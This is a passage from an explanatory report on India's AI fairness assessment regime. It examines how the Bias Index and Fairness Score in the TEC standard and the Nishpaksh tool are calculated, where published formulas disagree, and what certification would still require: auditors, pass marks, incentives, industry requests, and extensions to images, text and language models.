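| Distance from the baseline model, figures as published | 0 | 0.196 | 0.761 |

The predictions are identical in every row, but the racial bias model passes only in the fourth, and the gender bias model's index ranges from 0.316 to 1.073. The gender bias model does so badly under the 2022 ratio because men, the supposedly privileged group, receive positive predictions at a much lower rate than women. The paper claims that the baseline is the fairest of the three models, but only the last row supports this, and the formula used there guarantees that result.

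### Which version an assessor is using

Other researchers have started to publish Bias Indexes calculated by yet another method. Arthur and colleagues, at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, tested two versions of a simple classifier called Naive Bayes on several datasets, one plain and one they had corrected for bias. Their index, like the 2022 paper's, is based on distances from ideal values. On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, they report a Bias Index of 0.444 for the plain classifier and 0.188 for the corrected one, which gives Fairness Scores of 0.556 and 0.812.

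Arthur and colleagues print the root-mean-square formula, but their figures are simple averages of the distances. For the plain classifier on COMPAS, the four distances are 0.2159, 0.187, 0.37 and 1.0027, which have an average of 0.444 and a root mean square of 0.553. On the UCI Adult data, the corrected classifier passes with its reported Fairness Score of 0.909 but would fail with the 0.869 that the printed formula gives.

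A Bias Index therefore means little without its formula. The program may not use the formulas given in the Nishpaksh paper, since the definition may have been changed only for the experiment or written up incorrectly.

An assessor can check which formulas the program uses by running it on two invented datasets. In the first, both groups have identical results, so if the Bias Index is anything other than 0, the program is not measuring from ideal values. In the second, the model selects 30 of 100 unprivileged people and 60 of 100 privileged people. If disparate impact comes out as 0.5, the program uses the 2022 ratio, and if it comes out as 2, it uses the new one. It would be sensible to attach both results and the software's version number to the report.

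## What stands between a score and a certificate

Suppose our bank runs Nishpaksh on an improved loan model and gets a Fairness Score of 0.92. Before an applicant or a regulator could rely on that number as a certificate, several other things would have to exist:

- a body with the authority to issue certificates and withdraw them;
- accredited assessors, meaning people whose competence an outside body has checked;
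- a pass mark that applies to every developer;
- an expiry date and a rule for renewal;
- a reason for the bank to apply, because the TEC standard is voluntary.

Of the things a certificate needs beyond a score, the pass mark is the most developed. Agarwal's 2022 proposal suggests 0.9, but Prakash and colleagues leave the thresholds to the user. A certifier would also have to turn the periodic reassessment in Agarwal's proposal into an expiry date.

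### Five layers

Agarwal wrote *A five-layer framework for AI governance* with Manisha Nene of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. In their scheme, each layer makes the one above it more specific. A law may require AI to be fair, a standard defines what that involves, a procedure sets out how to check it, tools do the measuring, and a certification system confirms the result. They apply the scheme to fairness in India:

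| Layer | Main owners | What India has |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and policies | Governments, multilateral organisations | A national AI strategy, but no AI-specific law |
| Standards | Standards bodies | The TEC standard |
| Assessment procedures | Standards bodies | The TEC standard |
| Tools and metrics | Academia, researchers, industry | Nishpaksh, the Bias Index and the Fairness Score |
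| Certification | Developers, auditors | "Evolving" |

India has a detailed procedure for assessing fairness, but no law obliges anyone to follow it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems, including a check for bias, but Agarwal and Nene point out that it has no detailed procedure or benchmark for fairness.

On the bottom layer, they report discussions about certification based on the TEC standard and Nishpaksh, and proposals for leading academic institutions to open laboratories where developers could voluntarily have their systems assessed. They name no laboratory, say the plans are at an early stage, and think a formal system may need policy support.

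MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November, according to *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners. The drafting committee sees no need for a separate AI law at present and prefers voluntary measures, including audits that lead to certification marks. The guidelines give the example of "Certification for AI tools in telecom, education, health, law" and assign TEC and the Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, to develop certification standards. But they name no body to issue certificates or accredit assessors, and they set no pass mark.

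The committee also seems unsure of the TEC standard's status. One annexure correctly lists it as issued, while another calls it a draft, more than two years after TEC published the final version. The action plan lists common standards on fairness as a medium-term task, and PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's February summary, still does. If the committee regarded the TEC standard as the common one, that task would presumably be further along.

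The Bureau of Indian Standards is preparing a second Indian text on the subject. Its *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TR 24027* (2025) is identical to an international technical report on bias in AI, which describes ways to measure bias throughout a system's life. The two Indian texts could complement each other, but a certificate would have to specify which one the assessor had used. The committee also wants India's AI Safety Institute to draft standards, metrics and testing frameworks, so at least three public bodies now have some claim to setting standards for AI fairness.

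### Self-certification and outside certification

Prakash and colleagues present Nishpaksh's report as suitable for both self-certification and an outside audit. Certifying its own model would be cheaper for the bank and wouldn't require sharing customer data. But the bank would rate its own risk of bias, choose its own metrics and decide which groups to compare. Agarwal and Nene write that developers run internal assessments but generally don't issue certificates based on them, and that self-certification without outside oversight isn't enough to hold a developer to account.

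The term "self-certification" can mislead. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* use it for firms that "validate their results through auditors or standards bodies", which most people would call outside certification. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone who tested a "self-certified" Indian system.

Agarwal and Nene cite CertifAIEd, a programme of IEEE, the international engineers' association, as a working example of outside certification. It assesses the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems and awards a certificate and a mark that the developer can display. IEEE also trains assessors. India has no equivalent yet for the TEC standard, although assessors who follow that standard measure fairness in much more detail than CertifAIEd does, since CertifAIEd covers ethics in general.

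CertifAIEd does not completely separate advice from certification, either. Peter Weinelt, a senior Vienna city official, says on IEEE's page that the city drew on IEEE's expertise while developing its software and had it certified. Such advice probably improves the product, but it also gives the adviser some interest in a favourable verdict.

BSA opposed outside audits altogether when it commented on TEC's draft in January 2023. It argued that there was no agreement on how to audit AI for bias and no professional body to train auditors or hold them to ethical rules. The quality of audits would therefore vary, probably with their price. It also worried about auditors misusing sensitive personal data.

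These were reasonable objections in 2023, and they are somewhat weaker now. Two auditors who run the same version of Nishpaksh with the same data and settings should get nearly the same score, whatever they charge, though they could still disagree about which settings to use. The software is open source, so an auditor could keep the data private by supervising a test on the bank's own computers. The lack of an auditing profession is harder to fix. BSA also had an interest in the outcome, since its members, which include IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, make the kind of systems that auditors would examine.

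### Universities as auditors

The argument for university laboratories is that they are less likely than commercial auditors to have corporate conflicts of interest. A firm that also sells consulting to a bank has an obvious reason not to fail the bank's loan model, and a university can better afford to lose a client. But a laboratory that depends on fees still wants developers to come back, and developers can shop around for a lenient one. A public university that relies on government grants may also find it awkward to fail a government system.

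IIIT Delhi has a different conflict of interest because it has a stake in Nishpaksh, though no obvious stake in whether a particular bank passes. If its laboratory audited the bank and found a fault in Nishpaksh, the auditors would have to report a fault in their colleagues' work. This is a practical concern because the published test contains errors.

The overlap extends beyond the university. Agarwal helped devise the Fairness Score, signed the memorandum for TEC and co-wrote the software paper. BSA addressed its comments on the draft standard to him at TEC, and he co-wrote the paper that reports the case for university auditors. He and Kavita Bhatia of the IndiaAI Mission, which funds Nishpaksh, were among the eleven members of the committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which give TEC its role in certification.

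None of this is evidence of bad faith, but it is hard for people who designed a measure to notice that it measures the wrong thing. An outsider should look for problems like the weaknesses of the Fairness Score.

The overlap is a reason to separate the jobs, but universities could still take part. IIIT Delhi could maintain the software, universities with no part in the project could carry out the audits, and a body other than TEC could accredit those universities. Someone independent of both partners should also test the program on data whose correct scores are known.

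### Why a developer would apply

A voluntary certificate mostly attracts developers who expect to pass. If our bank suspects that its model is unfair to women, the bank can choose not to apply, and nobody will be able to infer anything from its lack of a certificate until most of its competitors have one.

To draw in more firms, the committee suggests giving those that adopt voluntary safeguards government ratings or endorsements, and access to regulatory sandboxes where they can test products under relaxed rules. It also proposes tax rebates for small businesses on "certified solutions". The rebates could be effective because customers would then ask for certificates, but no one can claim one until the government decides which certificates qualify.

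Cost, however, is a reason to keep certification simple, especially for small developers. Agarwal and Nene suggest subsidised certification, simpler tools and training. Amlan Mohanty, a policy researcher who also served on the drafting committee, similarly argues that voluntary schemes must be easy for firms with limited resources to implement. Nishpaksh is free, but the bank would still have to pay for an auditor and for collecting data on protected attributes.

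A regulator could require a certificate. According to BSA, TEC's draft anticipated that some sector regulators might do so, and BSA objected that this would undermine a voluntary standard. The committee advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals unless they are necessary, but expects some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures.

Lending may be one of the first areas where this happens. According to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the Reserve Bank of India's digital lending rules will likely include fairness audits and disclosures about AI credit scoring. If the Reserve Bank accepted a TEC assessment as such an audit, our bank would have a much better reason than government endorsement to get one.

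### What industry asked for

*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* summarizes the final standard, and this summary helps establish which of BSA's and nasscom's requests TEC accepted.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | Cover the whole life of a system | Met: the stages run from data collection to deployment |
| BSA | Apply the standard only to high-risk systems | Not met, but the amount of testing depends on the risk |
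| BSA | Make the scoring less prescriptive | Not met: the Bias Index and Fairness Score remain |
| BSA | Use self-assessment instead of outside audits | Partly met: the standard suits both |
| nasscom | Add examples from several sectors | Unclear for the standard; the Nishpaksh paper has no thresholds for any sector |
| nasscom | Try the standard on government AI | The Nishpaksh paper reports only a test on American court data |
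| nasscom | Consider a label based on the score | The 2025 guidelines favour certification marks, but don't link them to the Fairness Score |
| nasscom | Set up sandboxes with financial regulators | The 2025 guidelines propose sandboxes, without mentioning the standard |

BSA also wanted TEC to distinguish between developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. The summary doesn't make this distinction, though a summary could easily omit it. The distinction would matter a great deal for a certificate. Suppose our bank bought its loan model from a software company that had tested it on city applicants. The company knows what was in the training data, but only the bank can see how the model treats villagers. A certificate issued to the company would cover the model as tested, and the bank would need a separate assessment of its own use. Renewal would also depend on the bank, because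 it holds the records of later decisions.

Nasscom also asked for developers to mask personal information when they build a model. Masking names and addresses is compatible with a fairness test, but if developers also mask sex or caste, the assessor cannot tell which group each person belongs to and so cannot compare the groups.

The trial that nasscom proposed on Digi Yatra, the airport face-recognition system, would have been limited because the standard covers only supervised models and tabular data. An assessor could still make a table recording each passenger's group and whether the gate recognised them, then compare error rates between groups. This would show whether the system fails some groups more often, but the assessor would have to examine the images to find out why.

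### Images, text and language models

*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, which Agarwal wrote with Nene and Mayashankar Kumar of TEC, is a proposal to fill this gap. For images, it covers bias in which people appear in a dataset, in how the camera frames them and in how annotators label them. It recommends four kinds of check:

- Convert visible characteristics, such as age and sex, into a table and run ordinary statistical tests on it.
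- Plot the images in a simplified form and see whether demographic groups cluster together.
- Train a model on one dataset and test it on others. An assessor can also train a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. If it guesses well, each dataset has quirks that a model could learn by mistake.
- Produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

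For text, the main suggestion is the Word Embedding Association Test. Language software represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which tends to be similar for words with related meanings. The test compares a word's average similarity to male terms with its average similarity to female terms. If "engineer" scores 0.5 for male terms and 0.3 for female terms, the difference is 0.2, whereas an unbiased word would have a difference of 0. The full test makes this comparison for sets of words, such as two groups of professions, and a related test does the same with sentences. Assessors can also swap "he" and "she" in a test text and check whether the software performs equally well on both versions.

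Agarwal, Kumar and Nene would also use the embedding tests on large language models, along with tests of what the models write. An assessor could give a model two sentences that differ only in the group they mention and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Or the assessor could have the model write about different groups and use a second model to rate how negative each text is. They cite research in which ChatGPT's letters of recommendation associated leadership more strongly with men.

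Many of these tests would be hard to turn into a Fairness Score. The Bias Index needs numbers with known ideal values. The word association test produces such a number, but a saliency map is a picture that someone has to interpret. Even numerical scores may be on different scales, so one could dominate the index, as disparate impact already does. Most of the examples for text concern gender, so to test for caste bias, Indian assessors would need their own word lists, perhaps of surnames, in several languages.

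Prakash and colleagues plan to extend Nishpaksh to images and text. The draft recommendation on conversational AI from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, may extend the two scores to voice chatbots sooner. Agarwal and Nene list it as still under development in January 2025. Its adoption would partly meet another of BSA's requests, that India's standard align with international ones.

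The formulas could work for a chatbot if someone defined a favourable outcome. For a phone company's voice assistant, that outcome might be correctly identifying the caller's request, and the groups might be speakers with different regional accents. Open-ended advice is harder to score because two callers can get different answers that are both good.

### Uptake

By November 2026, Nishpaksh had about 1,100 views on AIKosh but only four downloads. The "Fairness & Bias" toolkit on the same page had 17 downloads from 125 views.

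The download count leaves out copies taken from GitHub, and downloads are a poor measure of assessments anyway. One auditor could test dozens of systems with one copy, and a student might download the program and never run it. Published assessment reports would be better evidence, but developers have little reason to publish them while no certificate depends on the result.
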